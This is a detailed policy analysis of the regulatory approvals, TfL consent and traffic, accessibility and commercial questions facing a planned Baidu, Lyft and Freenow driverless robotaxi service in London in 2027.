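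A safety case cannot replace experience of operating without a human driver, which the first driverless cars in London would gain slowly. Ten cars each driving 100 miles a day would need more than four and a half years without an injury collision to show that they were safer than the average London driver. If the service opens in 2027, regulators will have to allow it before that proof exists. They could limit the risk by allowing only a few cars on easier streets at first, and more only after reviewing every collision and serious near miss.

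## National approvals needed to remove the safety driver

Baidu and Freenow can test the RT6 in Brent without special permission, but they need several approvals before removing the safety driver. The government opened a pilot approval process for driverless services in May 2026. It intends to replace much of that process in the second half of 2027, when the rest of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes effect.

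### Testing under the Code of Practice

The Brent tests fall under a code of practice for automated vehicle trials, which the government first published in 2019. Connick (2026) told the London Assembly in *Automated passenger services permitting in London* that a company can test automated cars on public roads without a special permit if it obeys ordinary traffic law. The car must be roadworthy and insured, and a competent person with the right category of driving licence must be ready, able and willing to take control at all times.

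Under the Code, companies should also train these people, write a safety case for the trial, record data and work with local authorities and the emergency services. The Code is not legally binding, but a court may consider whether a company followed it.

The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) describes the government as giving permission for such tests and TfL as having no say. Connick, a deputy director at the government's Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles, describes rules that the company must follow but no permission. The start of the Brent tests is therefore not evidence that officials had judged the RT6 safe.

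An empty driver's seat would not prove that Baidu and Freenow had national approval for self-driving. According to *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), the government's guidance for local authorities, the person responsible for a test car may be "in or out of the vehicle". If someone supervised an RT6 remotely and had to be ready to take over, the car would still be on trial and would not count as self-driving in law.

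### The approvals in the pilot

The passenger-permit part of the 2024 Act came into force on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026 enter into force* (2026). Two Department for Transport agencies run the pilot. The Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA) assesses the car, and the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) the passenger service.

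| Approval | Who decides | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle approval | VCA | Whether the car meets the technical rules for registration |
| Vehicle special order | VCA, for the transport secretary | Which rules the car need not follow, and on what conditions |
| Listing | Transport secretary, after the VCA's assessment | Whether the car can safely and lawfully drive itself |
| APS permit | DVSA, for the transport secretary | Whether the company may carry passengers |

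Most services will probably need both type approval and a special order. *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), the Department for Transport's official guidance for applicants, treats them as separate steps, although Wong's *The new GB self-driving pilot scheme and Automated Passenger Service Pilot guidance* presents them as alternatives. A car normally needs type approval, which covers a whole model, or individual approval before its owner can register it. The special order then exempts the car from rules that a driverless car cannot follow. The department gives the example of regulation 107 of the 1986 rules on the construction and use of vehicles, which restricts leaving a vehicle unattended.

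The power to list vehicles comes from an older law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. The transport secretary can list a vehicle that can safely drive itself in at least some situations and may lawfully do so on British roads. A vehicle is "driving itself" only if nobody is controlling it or needs to monitor it. The special order helps meet the requirement of lawful use, because a driverless car without an exemption would break the rule on unattended vehicles.

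A listing will probably cover the car only within its operational design domain, such as on a set of streets or in all weather except snow. The list is public, and the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Piloting of Self-Driving Vehicles* directs readers to it, so anyone will be able to see when the RT6 has been listed.

### Evidence about the car and the control centre

To get a special order and a listing, Baidu would have to show that its driving system is at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". It would submit a safety case and let the VCA audit how it develops and tests the software. The agency would then check the evidence with its own tests on roads, on tracks and in simulation. It would also assess whether Baidu's simulator, Apollo World, was suitable before Baidu could rely on its results.

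Much of the assessment follows a United Nations regulation on automated driving that was still a draft when the department published its guidance in March 2026. Applicants can propose a different assessment if they explain why the standard one does not suit them and show that theirs is equivalent.

The department expects that cars without a driver's seat or manual controls will probably fail to get ordinary vehicle approval, because the rules do not yet cater for them. The RT6's steering wheel is therefore an advantage, and Baidu has a good reason to leave it in for London, although it once advertised removing the wheel as a way to make space.

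Remote driving is a much bigger problem. Under the pilot guidance, the operator must show that remote help for the driving system is "limited to advice only". Baidu used remote driving in Wuhan, so for London it would have to change that or convince the VCA that remote driving was acceptable in some narrow case, such as moving a car after its automated system had switched off. It would also have to demonstrate how fast and reliable the mobile connection is and, especially after the Wuhan stoppage, what the car does when the connection fails.

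The guidance does not rule out a control centre in China, but some of its expectations would be awkward to meet there. The operator should have a UK-registered doctor assess staff whose health affects safety. Remote staff may need a UK driving licence, depending on their role. The operator must also assess the risk of an employee misusing access to the cars, and the DVSA will consider where the staff work.

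Lyft and Baidu would also need an incident plan. It should cover how firefighters can open a car, stop it from driving off and move it if it is damaged, and how stranded passengers will reach their destinations. The DVSA would read the companies' procedures and then visit the site to check whether staff follow them.

The VCA will attach conditions to each special order, including a requirement that the operator tell the agency about certain hardware or software changes before making them. Which updates count will vary between pilots, so a developer that updates its software every month could face frequent checks or very few. The order also identifies each car by its registration or chassis number, so Freenow could not expand the fleet just by shipping in more RT6s.

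### What the DVSA asks before it grants a permit

The DVSA assesses whether the applicant is trustworthy, has enough money and can run a passenger service safely, but not whether the car can drive itself. Applying is free for now, although the government intends to introduce fees.

An operational plan has to describe the service area, control centres, parking and charging sites, insurance and help for disabled passengers. A separate safety plan covers passengers in distress, evacuations, people who interfere with the cars and what happens if the whole service fails.

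The DVSA may also consider the applicant's experience of running passenger services in other countries, including whether an authority there has suspended or withdrawn a permit. Freenow might apply instead of Baidu, with Baidu as its supplier, but the DVSA could still reasonably ask about Wuhan. Freenow would remain responsible for Baidu's part of the work and would have to show how it supervised Baidu.

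The DVSA consults the police, other emergency services and the authorities that manage the affected roads before it decides. It also needs TfL's consent for a service like Freenow's.

### Permit length, suspension and scrutiny in the Lords

A permit can last up to five years, but the first ones will last about 12 to 18 months, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated Passenger Services permitting scheme Government Response* (2026). In the government's public consultation, 52% of the 136 people who answered the question about the five-year maximum supported it and 36% opposed it. The opponents' most common reason was that the technology is changing too fast for permits of more than a year. The shorter first permits, which 63% of respondents supported, partly meet that objection.

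A permit holder can apply for renewal between six and two months before the permit expires. With a 12-month permit, Freenow would have to apply between the sixth and tenth months, so the DVSA might have only half a year of driverless operation to judge. If the agency took too long to decide, the permit would continue until it made a decision, up to the five-year limit.

The DVSA can change, suspend or withdraw a permit, and has a separate procedure for urgent cases. The company can ask for an internal review. The government can also revoke the special order if the operator breaks its conditions. Revocation alone would probably stop a driverless service, because the cars would lose their exemption from the ordinary rules.

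Permit holders must report collisions, injuries and dangerous near misses within 24 hours. They must report less critical incidents, including a car's failure to reach a minimal risk condition, "without unreasonable delay". A repeat of the Wuhan incident would almost certainly fall under the 24-hour rule, at least as a dangerous near miss.

Parliament had little opportunity to examine these arrangements before they took effect. The regulations went through the negative procedure, which makes regulations law without a vote unless one of the Houses objects. UK Parliament's record, *Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations 2026* (2026), shows that a House of Lords committee considered them on 19 May, four days after they came into force. Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee's *2nd Report* (2026) drew them to the special attention of the House, which the committee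 does when it thinks an instrument deserves a closer look, for example because it raises important policy questions. The report could not block the regulations, and in late June Connick still described them as the law in force.

Roads minister Lightwood told Parliament in April that the government had already made one change after its public consultation: emergency services would receive a wider range of information about the vehicles, including information unrelated to safety (Lightwood, 2026, *Automated passenger services permitting scheme*). Lightwood also promised independent assessment and monitoring of every service.

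### Which licence a safety driver needs

The safety drivers in Brent need only an ordinary driving licence for the type of vehicle, as long as they carry no passengers. Once they carry members of the public, the requirement depends on how the company has licensed the service.

Uber and Wayve operate under London's existing minicab rules. TfL licensed their cars as private hire vehicles, so each needs a driver with a private hire licence (The Next Web, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, 2026). This requirement applies however well the software drives.

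A company can also get an APS permit for a trial with safety drivers, if the trial's purpose is to develop self-driving vehicles. The drivers must then hold a taxi or private hire licence, which can come from anywhere in the country. The government wants this partly because the licence makes drivers eligible for an enhanced criminal record check. About 90% of consultation respondents thought safety drivers should face the same checks as taxi and minicab drivers.

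A car being trialled with a safety driver apparently does not need a listing, because a person is still in charge of it. Under the applicants' guidance, services that rely on a safety driver do not qualify for the driverless pilot.

### The full Automated Vehicles Act

When the rest of the 2024 Act takes effect, authorisation will replace listing. The transport secretary will authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally, and a company, called the authorised self-driving entity, will have to take continuing responsibility for how the vehicle drives. This company will usually be the manufacturer or the developer of the driving system, so for the RT6 it would probably be Baidu.

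A car with nobody in the driving seat will also need a licensed "no-user-in-charge operator", a company that must detect and respond to problems during a journey and look after maintenance. Lyft or Freenow would be a natural choice, but Baidu could also do it, and one company may hold both roles. Having a licensed operator would at least make clear who has to act if 30 robotaxis stop at once. During the pilot, the permit holder and its partners share these duties.

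APS permits will continue, and the government expects to bar no-user-in-charge operators from carrying passengers without one. This would effectively make the permit compulsory for driverless taxi services. The permit's conditions will probably focus on passenger matters such as accessibility and punctuality, since other companies will be responsible for the vehicle.

The Act's safety standard is that of careful and competent human drivers. This is harder to meet than an average-driver standard, and it is also harder to measure because nobody collects separate crash statistics for careful drivers. The statement of safety principles is supposed to explain what the standard means in practice.

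The government began asking for views on the statement of safety principles in June 2025 and published the results a year later (Department for Transport, *Automated vehicles*, 2025). It then consulted on a draft until September 2026. Officials would use the statement to authorise vehicles and to review each fleet's performance every year, according to a letter to MPs about that consultation (Department for Transport, 2026). The final version does not appear to have been published by early December. The pilot uses almost the same standard, so Baidu can apply without waiting for the final version, but the Vehicle Certification Agency will have to judge the first cars without a settled national definition of that standard.

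Much of the remaining law is also unfinished. Almost all of the Act depends on further regulations (Wright, Argo and Machin, *UK government's call for evidence on automated vehicle regulation*, 2026). The government collected evidence for these until March 2026. In July it put rules on marketing automated vehicles before Parliament (UK Parliament, *Automated Vehicles (Marketing Restrictions) Regulations 2026 Work package*, 2026). Companies still need detailed rules on authorisation and operator licences before they can use the permanent system.

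### Who answers for a crash

If an RT6 turned across a cyclist's path in Brent and injured her during the current tests, the safety driver would be responsible like any other driver, even if the software was steering. The police could investigate the driver for careless driving. The cyclist would normally claim against the car's insurance, and the driver's employer could be liable too. The same would apply to a passenger service with a safety driver.

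In a driverless pilot, the 2018 Act would make the insurer of a listed car directly liable for an accident the car caused while driving itself. In a letter to a fellow peer, transport minister Hendy (2025) said this gives victims a single point of contact for compensation. Victims would not have to find out whether a camera, a line of code or a maintenance crew was at fault. The insurer could pay a victim less if they had helped to cause the accident. After paying, it could try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, possibly Baidu.

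Remote driving could complicate the cyclist's claim. A car is not "driving itself" under the 2018 Act while a person controls it, so if someone in a control centre was steering, an insurer might argue that its special liability did not apply. She might then have to prove that the remote driver was negligent. The advice-only rule largely avoids this problem.

The 2018 Act covers compensation, not who should be prosecuted. During the pilot, the authorities' most direct response to dangerous driving by the software would be to suspend the service. Once the 2024 Act is fully in force, regulators will also be able to penalise the self-driving entity or the operator. They would pursue the entity if the software misjudged the cyclist's speed, or the operator if staff had ignored a warning about the brakes. The insurer would still pay the cyclist first. The passengers would not be responsible for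 how the car drove at any stage.

### Approvals obtained by December 2026

On 4 September 2026, The Next Web reported that no operator had completed even the first stage of the APS process in London. Uber and Wayve's cars still had licensed drivers at the start of November, according to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026). No company appears to have announced a London permit since then, and probably none held one on 5 December.

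Baidu, Lyft and Freenow do not appear to have announced a special order, listing or permit for the RT6, or an application for one. They would have good reason to publicise an approval, so their silence suggests that they have none. It is weaker evidence that they have not applied. The agencies expect long discussions before a formal application, and these can take place in private. The talks with officials that Lyft mentioned in July may have been part of these discussions.

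### Possible routes to a launch in 2027

Freenow's quickest way to carry paying passengers would be to use a safety driver, as Uber and Wayve do. In August, TfL approved up to 15 of their cars for a one-year trial, and the service opened on 3 September, The Next Web reported in *Uber and Wayve launch London’s first robotaxi service, with a safety driver*. If TfL licensed the RT6 as a private hire vehicle, Freenow could open a similar service in early 2027. That would keep the companies' July promise but miss their October goal of going driverless.

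Freenow could also get an APS permit with safety drivers in early 2027. This would take more paperwork than the minicab route and still need TfL's consent, but it would give Freenow experience with the DVSA. Once the RT6 had its special order and listing, Freenow could apply to change the permit and remove the drivers.

A driverless passenger service in early 2027 looks unlikely. Baidu would first have to adapt its remote support and then get the RT6 through an assessment. No company is known to have finished that assessment in London, so there is no known example of how long it takes.

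Baidu could instead start with driverless tests without passengers, as it did in Hong Kong. These tests would need a special order and a listing but no APS permit, so they would not need TfL's consent. If the RT6 appeared on the public list by the spring or early summer, a driverless passenger service before the end of 2027 would be plausible.

Waiting for the full Act would be risky for the companies. If it took effect on 1 October 2027, they would have three months to secure authorisation, an operator's licence and a permit under untested rules. If it took effect in December, they would almost certainly miss the target. The pilot is the more realistic route even for a launch late in the year, but the companies would need to know how the government planned to treat existing pilots when authorisation replaced listing.

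The government designed the pilot for small deployments, so it would suit a few dozen cars but not hundreds.

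## Transport for London's power to refuse a service

Even if the national agencies approve the RT6, Transport for London (TfL) can stop a driverless Freenow service by refusing consent. Any automated service that would need a taxi or minicab licence if a person were driving needs this consent. TfL licenses taxis and minicabs throughout Greater London, so a single consent would cover Brent and every other borough. A service that also ran in Watford, just outside London, would need consent from the council there too.

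### The six-week decision

The government's guidance for local authorities, *Automated passenger service permits*, encourages companies to discuss their plans informally with TfL before they apply. These talks have no time limit. The company then applies to the DVSA. Once the DVSA is content for the application to proceed, it sends TfL a formal request for consent.

TfL then has six weeks to consent or refuse. If it doesn't reply, or refuses without giving written reasons, the law treats that as consent. If it refuses with written reasons, the DVSA cannot grant the permit and the application ends. The Automated Vehicles Act gives companies no specific right of appeal. They could use TfL's internal procedures or seek judicial review, but a judge would normally consider only whether TfL had acted lawfully.

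Once the six weeks have started, TfL cannot make its agreement conditional on Freenow running fewer cars. It has to negotiate changes like that before the formal request. Christina Calderato, TfL's director of strategy, said that TfL would have "no further ongoing role once vehicles are out on the street" (Wright, 2026, *London, not Whitehall, should be in charge of 'robotaxi' rollout*).

Freenow would need TfL's consent again to add cars later, because it would have to change its permit. TfL could therefore keep the fleet small by agreeing to a modest first application and refusing the next one. But it could not shrink a fleet that was already running. If the DVSA proposed to restrict or suspend a service after a crash, it would have to consider TfL's views but would not need its agreement.

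Brent Council has less influence and could not veto the service. The DVSA would consult it as a traffic authority, because it manages most of the borough's streets other than the main roads. If the council objected to a pick-up point outside a school, for example, the DVSA could add a restriction to the permit.

### What TfL may consider

The Act does not list grounds for refusal. The guidance suggests that TfL consider whether the service fits local transport policy, where and when it would run, the number and type of cars, and the pick-up and drop-off points. TfL may also ask where the cars would park and charge, how much they would drive empty between trips, and how the service would support local accessibility.

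TfL does not have to assess whether the car can drive itself safely and legally, because the national agencies are responsible for that. The guidance does not forbid TfL from considering it, but a company could probably challenge a refusal based on TfL's own opinion of the driving software more easily than one based on traffic. Some problems involve both the software and traffic. For example, a robotaxi that waits too long at a junction may be safe but still delay the bus behind it.

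A TfL spokesperson told Wright, in *How will ‘robotaxis’ work in London?*, that the rollout "must support the aims of the Mayor's transport strategy". The 2018 strategy sets targets for traffic, road deaths and the share of trips made without a car. TfL (2025) promised to "explore, influence and manage" new transport services and to take part in trials of self-driving vehicles where there was a business case and funding.

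Companies still do not know what would satisfy TfL in practice. In October 2026, TfL was drafting guidance for applicants but had given no publication date. A company could legally apply without the guidance and start the six-week period, but it would risk a refusal. Wright reported in mid-October that Freenow and Baidu, Uber and Wayve, and Waymo had not yet formally applied to the DVSA.

If the DVSA asked for consent on 20 November 2027, TfL could take until 31 December to reply. Freenow would have to reach that stage much earlier to launch in 2027, and the negotiations beforehand could take longer than TfL's decision.

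### The dispute between TfL and the government

TfL's commissioner, Andy Lord, told a London Assembly meeting in March 2026 that he feared the Department for Transport would end up with more control over automated vehicles than TfL, which would interfere with London's devolved powers. TaxiPoint's *Who should control London's robocabs?* quotes him as wanting TfL to be able to enforce rules on commercial services and recover the cost. He also said that no driverless vehicle would meet TfL's existing private hire rules.

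By late April, *Khan and Alexander face standoff over Robotaxi approval in London* (Stonham, 2026) described a confrontation between the Mayor, Sadiq Khan, and Heidi Alexander, then transport secretary. The government was hurrying to open its permit scheme while TfL warned that no vehicle met its licensing standards.

An APS permit replaces taxi and minicab law for the service it covers, so a driverless RT6 would not have to meet the private hire rules, which weakens Lord's point about them. The rules matter for companies that choose the minicab route, as Uber and Wayve did.

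In June, Connick gave the government's reasons for a national system. The Law Commissions, which recommend legal reforms, had advised it because the existing licence categories do not suit driverless vehicles well. For example, a car club lends cars for customers to drive, while a minicab firm supplies a driver, but that difference disappears if the car drives itself. The Law Commissions also thought that licensing self-driving vehicles would require specialist expertise and consistent standards. Connick added that the government had no plans to change TfL's role but would keep the system under review as services grew.

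These are good reasons for one national body to decide whether a car drives safely, but less convincing reasons for it to decide fleet size. Even if the same car drives equally well in Brent and Leeds, the two places have different amounts of spare road space. However, a company that had to negotiate a separate permit with every city would expand more slowly, and a city could use its power to protect existing services from competition.

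Each side also had reasons to blame the other for delays. The government had promised driverless services by spring 2026, and anonymous sources told the *Financial Times* that TfL's failure to produce guidelines had held them up. In *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year*, Kersley (2026) talked to TfL insiders, companies and researchers, and also pointed to infighting at TfL, a power struggle at City Hall and the limits of the technology.

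The politics have since moved in TfL's favour. Wright describes Keir Starmer's government as enthusiastic about robotaxis and its successor, led by Andy Burnham, as apparently uneasy about the pace. On 1 November EconoTimes reported that Khan was lobbying for more powers for TfL and had raised the possibility of capping the number of robotaxis, without naming a figure.

If ministers gave TfL the power to issue permits, they might do so when the rest of the Automated Vehicles Act takes effect. The licensing authority could then change while Freenow was trying to launch.

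### The London Assembly investigation

The London Assembly, an elected body that scrutinises the Mayor, began its own investigation in May 2026. According to the Assembly's *Autonomous Passenger Vehicles in London* (2026), its transport committee wanted to know who should license the services, whether they fit the Mayor's strategy, how accessible they would be and what London could learn from other cities. It also asked about "proprietary lock-in", the risk that a city comes to rely on a few private companies for transport.

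The companies tried to reassure the committee at its hearings. Wayve expected to run "dozens, not hundreds" of cars at first. Its representative, Sarah Gates, suggested that the cars could serve unmet need in outer London and perhaps replace car club vehicles. Ben Loewenstein of Waymo argued that cars that always kept to the speed limit would calm the traffic around them.

Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when robotaxis arrived there, questioned the companies' safety claims. The committee also heard that cars had hesitated and made unexpected manoeuvres, and that their operators had dealt poorly with the emergency services. It was not convinced by the companies' plans for passengers who are assaulted, coerced or taken ill.

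The committee's chair, Green Party politician Caroline Russell, found a 15-minute ride in a Wayve car "very smooth, really quite dull" and welcomed the idea of vehicles that obey speed limits and give cyclists room. But in August, after TfL approved Uber and Wayve's supervised trial, TaxiPoint reported that she did not yet expect TfL to consent to a fully autonomous service.

In October the committee concluded that it had not heard enough evidence to be persuaded that London should welcome robotaxis. It recommended that the government let TfL issue and withdraw permits and set fleet limits once the Act is fully in force. Until then, it wanted TfL to insist on strict safety standards, data sharing, clear arrangements with the police and emergency services, and monitoring of the miles cars drive empty. It also called for a plan to help drivers who might lose work.

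These recommendations do not bind TfL, but they are likely to influence its guidance, and a company that ignored them would give TfL reasons to refuse its service.

The committee commissioned a YouGov survey of 1,053 Londoners in June, which found that 42% opposed the vehicles and 29% supported them. Concerns included road danger (41%) and technical failure (39%), according to the London Assembly. The survey also found that 29% were likely to use the vehicles. Freenow's survey had a higher figure, 58%, perhaps because it asked about trying an autonomous vehicle, and people who would try one may not expect to use it regularly.

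Thomas Ableman, a former director of innovation at TfL, suggested another use for the technology. He told the committee that Oslo's public transport network was buying small automated vehicles to run fixed routes between thinly populated suburbs and transport hubs. A similar service could help people in outer London who have neither a car nor good public transport. On 3 December the Assembly asked the Mayor and TfL to research a model led by public transport (London Assembly's *Research required on other uses for autonomous vehicle technology* (2026)).

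### Would robotaxis add to traffic?

The Mayor wants to cut traffic by 10 to 15%. Russell called congestion the biggest question for TfL. CILT's *Former TfL director warns that driverless taxis could increase delays and congestion* (2026) reported concerns that robotaxis could conflict directly with the Mayor's strategy.

Freenow's first fleet would be too small to make a measurable difference to London's traffic. Fifty cars each driving 100 miles a day would cover 5,000 miles, compared with roughly 55 million for all vehicles in London. The risk to traffic would come from the fleet growing. Waymo's weekly trips in the United States increased tenfold in two years, and it had about a quarter of San Francisco's ride-hailing trips in 2025, according to unofficial estimates.

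At that scale, the effect on traffic depends on how far the cars drive empty and how their passengers would otherwise have travelled. If 30% of a robotaxi's miles are empty, it has to drive about 143 miles (100 ÷ 0.7) to carry a passenger 100 miles.

| What the robotaxi replaces | Vehicle miles saved | Vehicle miles driven | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving one's own car | 100 | 143 | +43 |
| A minicab that is empty equally often | 143 | 143 | 0 |
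| Bus, Tube, cycling or walking | 0 | 143 | +143 |
| No trip | 0 | 143 | +143 |

Studies of ride-hailing with human drivers suggest that the last two rows matter a great deal. Regina Clewlow and Gouri Shankar Mishra surveyed people in seven large American cities and estimated in 2017 that 49% to 61% of ride-hailing trips would otherwise have been made by walking, cycling or public transport, or not made at all. London has better public transport than most of those cities, so its robotaxis could draw even more passengers from buses and trains.

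Alejandro Henao measured how far ride-hailing drivers travel without a passenger by giving 416 rides for Uber and Lyft in Denver, and he surveyed his passengers. He and Wesley Marshall reported in 2019 that about 41% of his miles were empty. They estimated that ride-hailing led to about 84% more driving than the same passengers would otherwise have caused.

More driving can cause disproportionate delay on roads that are already full. Gregory Erhardt and colleagues estimated in 2019 that weekday traffic delays in San Francisco rose by 62% between 2010 and 2016, and would have risen by 22% without ride-hailing.

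Robotaxis could drive fewer empty miles than these services, because they don't have to drive home at the end of a shift and an operator can tell them to park until someone nearby books a ride. But they still have to drive to a depot for charging and cleaning. An empty mile also costs less when nobody is paid to drive it, so the operator has less reason to avoid one. Freenow will know when each car has a passenger, so it could easily report the empty mileage that the committee wants TfL to monitor.

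Freenow argues that robotaxis will draw people away from private cars. This would free up parking space, but it would not reduce traffic by itself. As the first row of the table shows, a car that takes someone to work and then leaves empty drives further than one that stays parked outside the office.

The argument is stronger if people sell their cars. A household that used to drive 5,000 miles a year might travel 1,500 of them by robotaxi and the rest by bus, by Tube or on foot. The robotaxis would drive about 2,140 miles to provide those trips, so traffic would fall by about 2,860 miles. However, four people without cars who each moved 500 miles a year from the bus to a robotaxi would cancel out that reduction. About 42% of London households had no car at the 2021 census, so Freenow has many potential customers who don't own cars.

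Sharing rides would help limit traffic. In 2015 the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental research body, simulated self-driving taxis replacing every car and bus trip in Lisbon while the metro kept running. When strangers shared the taxis, the city needed only about a tenth of its cars, but the total distance driven still rose by 6%, compared with 44% when each taxi carried one party at a time.

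Freenow could give TfL better evidence by surveying a sample of passengers about how they would have made each trip without a robotaxi and whether they had given up a car. Promises about future car ownership are hard to check before a launch, so TfL might reasonably allow a small fleet first and make any expansion depend on the survey results.

### The Mayor's other targets

The Mayor wants walking, cycling and public transport to make up 80% of trips by 2041, up from a little under two-thirds now. A robotaxi ride counts as a car trip, so it moves London away from the target if it replaces a bus ride and makes no difference if it replaces a minicab. A ride to a station for a longer train journey could help, because TfL classifies a trip by its main stage. Robotaxis therefore suit outer London, including parts of Brent, better than the centre, where most people can already walk to a station.

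The Mayor's other aim for 2041, called Vision Zero, is to eliminate deaths and serious injuries from collisions on London's streets. In 2024, these collisions killed about 110 people and seriously injured more than 3,500. A robotaxi that drove better than the average minicab driver would help by replacing minicab trips. But it could increase the danger if it mostly replaced Tube journeys, because each trip would put another vehicle among pedestrians and cyclists.

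Lord told the Assembly that nobody yet knew whether automated vehicles would make London's streets safer overall. TfL can consider how much traffic the vehicles add as part of this question, while leaving the driving software to the national agencies.

### Disabled passengers

The London Assembly Transport Committee found that the automated vehicles on trial in London were not wheelchair accessible. That presumably includes the RT6, and Baidu does not appear to have announced a version with a ramp. The car's sliding rear door may help people who can walk but find it hard to get into an ordinary car, though it does not help those who need to travel in a wheelchair.

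Every London black cab must carry a wheelchair ramp. Under the Equality Act 2010, the driver must carry a passenger in a wheelchair, give reasonable help and charge nothing extra for it. Most minicabs cannot take someone seated in a wheelchair, but their drivers can fold a wheelchair and put it in the boot. The RT6 is therefore much less accessible than a black cab, and because it has no driver to help with a wheelchair, it is also less accessible than an ordinary minicab.

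A remote assistant could direct a blind passenger to the car or explain how to open the door, but could not lift a bag, fasten a seat belt or steady someone on the kerb. Matthew Wright of the GMB union, which represents drivers, argued that disabled passengers often rely on help and reassurance "only a human driver can provide" (GMB London's *TfL urged to ensure London drivers are 'not left behind'*). The union has an interest in making that argument, but the committee raised the same concern.

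Some disabled people would benefit from having no driver. Minicab drivers sometimes refuse guide dogs, although this is generally illegal, and a driverless car would have no driver to refuse them. People who find it hard to talk to strangers might prefer to travel alone. These passengers would still need an app that works with a screen reader and a car that stops where they can find it.

Freenow could partly solve this problem with the black cabs already on its app. It could send one, at the robotaxi fare, to anyone who needed a ramp, and publish how long those passengers waited compared with everyone else. Hina Bokhari, an Assembly member, mentioned claims that some robotaxi companies abroad carry wheelchair users for free. Waiting times would be a better test of equal service than price, because a free ride is of little use if it takes an hour to arrive.

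When the DVSA considers a permit application on the transport secretary's behalf, it must take into account how far the service would improve understanding of what older and disabled passengers need. The permit holder must then report on the steps it takes to meet those needs and to keep passengers safe. A company could meet this reporting duty even if it truthfully reported that its cars had carried no wheelchair users. Any stronger guarantee of access would have to come from the permit's conditions, or from TfL insisting on accessible vehicles before it agrees to the service.

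## How the service would run, what it would cost and who competes

If regulators approve a driverless service, a passenger could use the Freenow app to book a ride from Wembley to Willesden, about three and a half miles away in the same borough. She would enter both addresses, and the app would check that a robotaxi is available nearby and that the whole route lies inside the area where the cars are allowed to drive.

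Freenow does not appear to have described what the customer would see next, but Uber's London service is a likely model. The Irish Times reported that when one of Uber's self-driving cars is available, the app offers it to the customer at about the same price. If the customer declines, Uber sends a car with a driver.

If the passenger accepts the ride, the marketplace software assigns her a car, and Baidu's driving software drives it to her. The car needs a legal place to stop, which may be some way from her door. In China, Apollo Go's passengers identify themselves with the last digits of their phone number and press a button on a screen to set off. In London, the Freenow app could unlock the car instead.

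Baidu's software then drives her to Willesden. If a lorry blocks the road, the car may request advice from a control centre. If she feels ill, she needs someone who can talk to her and call an ambulance. That job is separate from advising the car, and a different company may do it. In Willesden the car stops beside the pavement, she gets out and Freenow charges her card. The car then goes to its next passenger or to a depot, where staff recharge it, clean it and look for lost property.

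### Who does each job

Baidu (2025) announced that Lyft would "own the operational value chain and marketplace", while Baidu would provide the vehicles, "technology validation" and technical support. Lyft's role is vaguely worded but presumably covers the depot work. Lyft's subsidiary Flexdrive already manages fleets of cars in the United States.

| Job | Who would do it | How clear this is |
|---|---|---|
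| Booking, price and payment | Lyft, through Freenow | Announced |
| Choosing a robotaxi or a human driver | Lyft, through Freenow | Follows from running the marketplace |
| Driving | Baidu's software | Announced |
| Charging, cleaning and depot | Lyft or a contractor | Follows from running daily operations |
| Remote help for the car | Probably Baidu | Not announced |
| Help for passengers | Probably Freenow | Not announced |
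| Owning the car | Unknown | Not announced |

The division of work becomes a problem when something goes wrong. If a car keeps stopping too far from the kerb, Lyft will get the complaints, but only Baidu can change the software. Lyft would need a contract that sets a deadline for Baidu to fix such faults.

### Why a small fleet needs human drivers

Lyft's chief executive, David Risher, said the hybrid network of robotaxis and human drivers would serve everything from late-night trips home to rides to Heathrow, Saha reported. A robotaxi allowed to drive only in Brent could not go to Heathrow, so the app would have to send a human driver.

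A few dozen cars could not serve the whole of London well even if they had permission to. If free cars stand at random points in an area, the average straight-line distance from a passenger to the nearest one is roughly:

distance = ½ × √(area ÷ number of free cars)

Greater London covers 1,572 square kilometres. If 15 cars in a fleet of 30 were free, the nearest would be about 5.1 kilometres away on average. Real streets might make the drive 30% longer, so at 12 mph the passenger would wait about 21 minutes. If the service covered only Brent, which is 43 square kilometres, the nearest of the same 15 cars would be about 850 metres away and the wait would be three and a half minutes.

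Freenow therefore has a strong reason to keep its first robotaxis in a small area. But few people travel only within one borough, and Freenow would soon lose its customers if it refused every trip across the boundary. Human drivers can take those trips, as well as passengers who need a wheelchair ramp. They can also pick up a passenger whose robotaxi breaks down, and keep the service running if a fault takes every robotaxi off the road.

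The benefit to other passengers would be small at first. Lyft promised faster pick-ups as the app adds vehicles. London has more than 120,000 taxi and minicab drivers, according to The Irish Times, so 30 cars would add very little, except perhaps in Brent at quiet times.

Danny O'Gorman, Freenow's UK manager, has also suggested that robotaxis could fill gaps at peak times, according to Open Council Network's *Transport Committee* (2026), an automated summary of a London Assembly hearing. But a robotaxi costs its owner nearly as much parked as working, so the owner will want it busy all day. Self-employed drivers bear the cost of waiting for work, so it is cheaper for the app to use them for the peaks. Unless Freenow commits to some other rule, it will be tempted to give the steady work to robotaxis and use drivers mainly for the peaks.

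### Why Lyft bought Freenow

Lyft agreed in April 2025 to buy Freenow from the carmakers BMW and Mercedes-Benz for €175m, then about $199m, according to Fortune (2025). Lyft expected the deal to add about €1bn to its annual bookings, the total that customers pay for rides. Until then, Lyft had operated almost entirely in the United States and Canada.

Lyft's purchase of Freenow made sense even without robotaxis. Since the start of 2024, people had opened Lyft's app 4.6 million times in Freenow's markets and Freenow's app 1.2 million times in Lyft's, according to Automotive World. Lyft had been unable to sell those people a ride. Bloomberg Law's *Lyft Completes Freenow Acquisition, Isn’t Planning to Cut Staff* (2025) reported that when the deal closed on 31 July 2025, both apps began prompting travelling customers to install the other. Lyft also said the deal would double its addressable market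 to more than 300 billion trips a year, but that figure includes trips in personal vehicles, most of which taxi apps will never replace.

London matters most to the European plan. In an interview for *‘This is very transformative for the business’* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Jeremy Bird, Lyft's head of global growth, compared London's place in Europe to New York's in America. Lyft was buying the UK business of Gett, whose app already had three-quarters of Greater London's black cab drivers. Bird expected combining Gett with Freenow to nearly double Lyft's rides in the capital and make it the largest app for black cabs.

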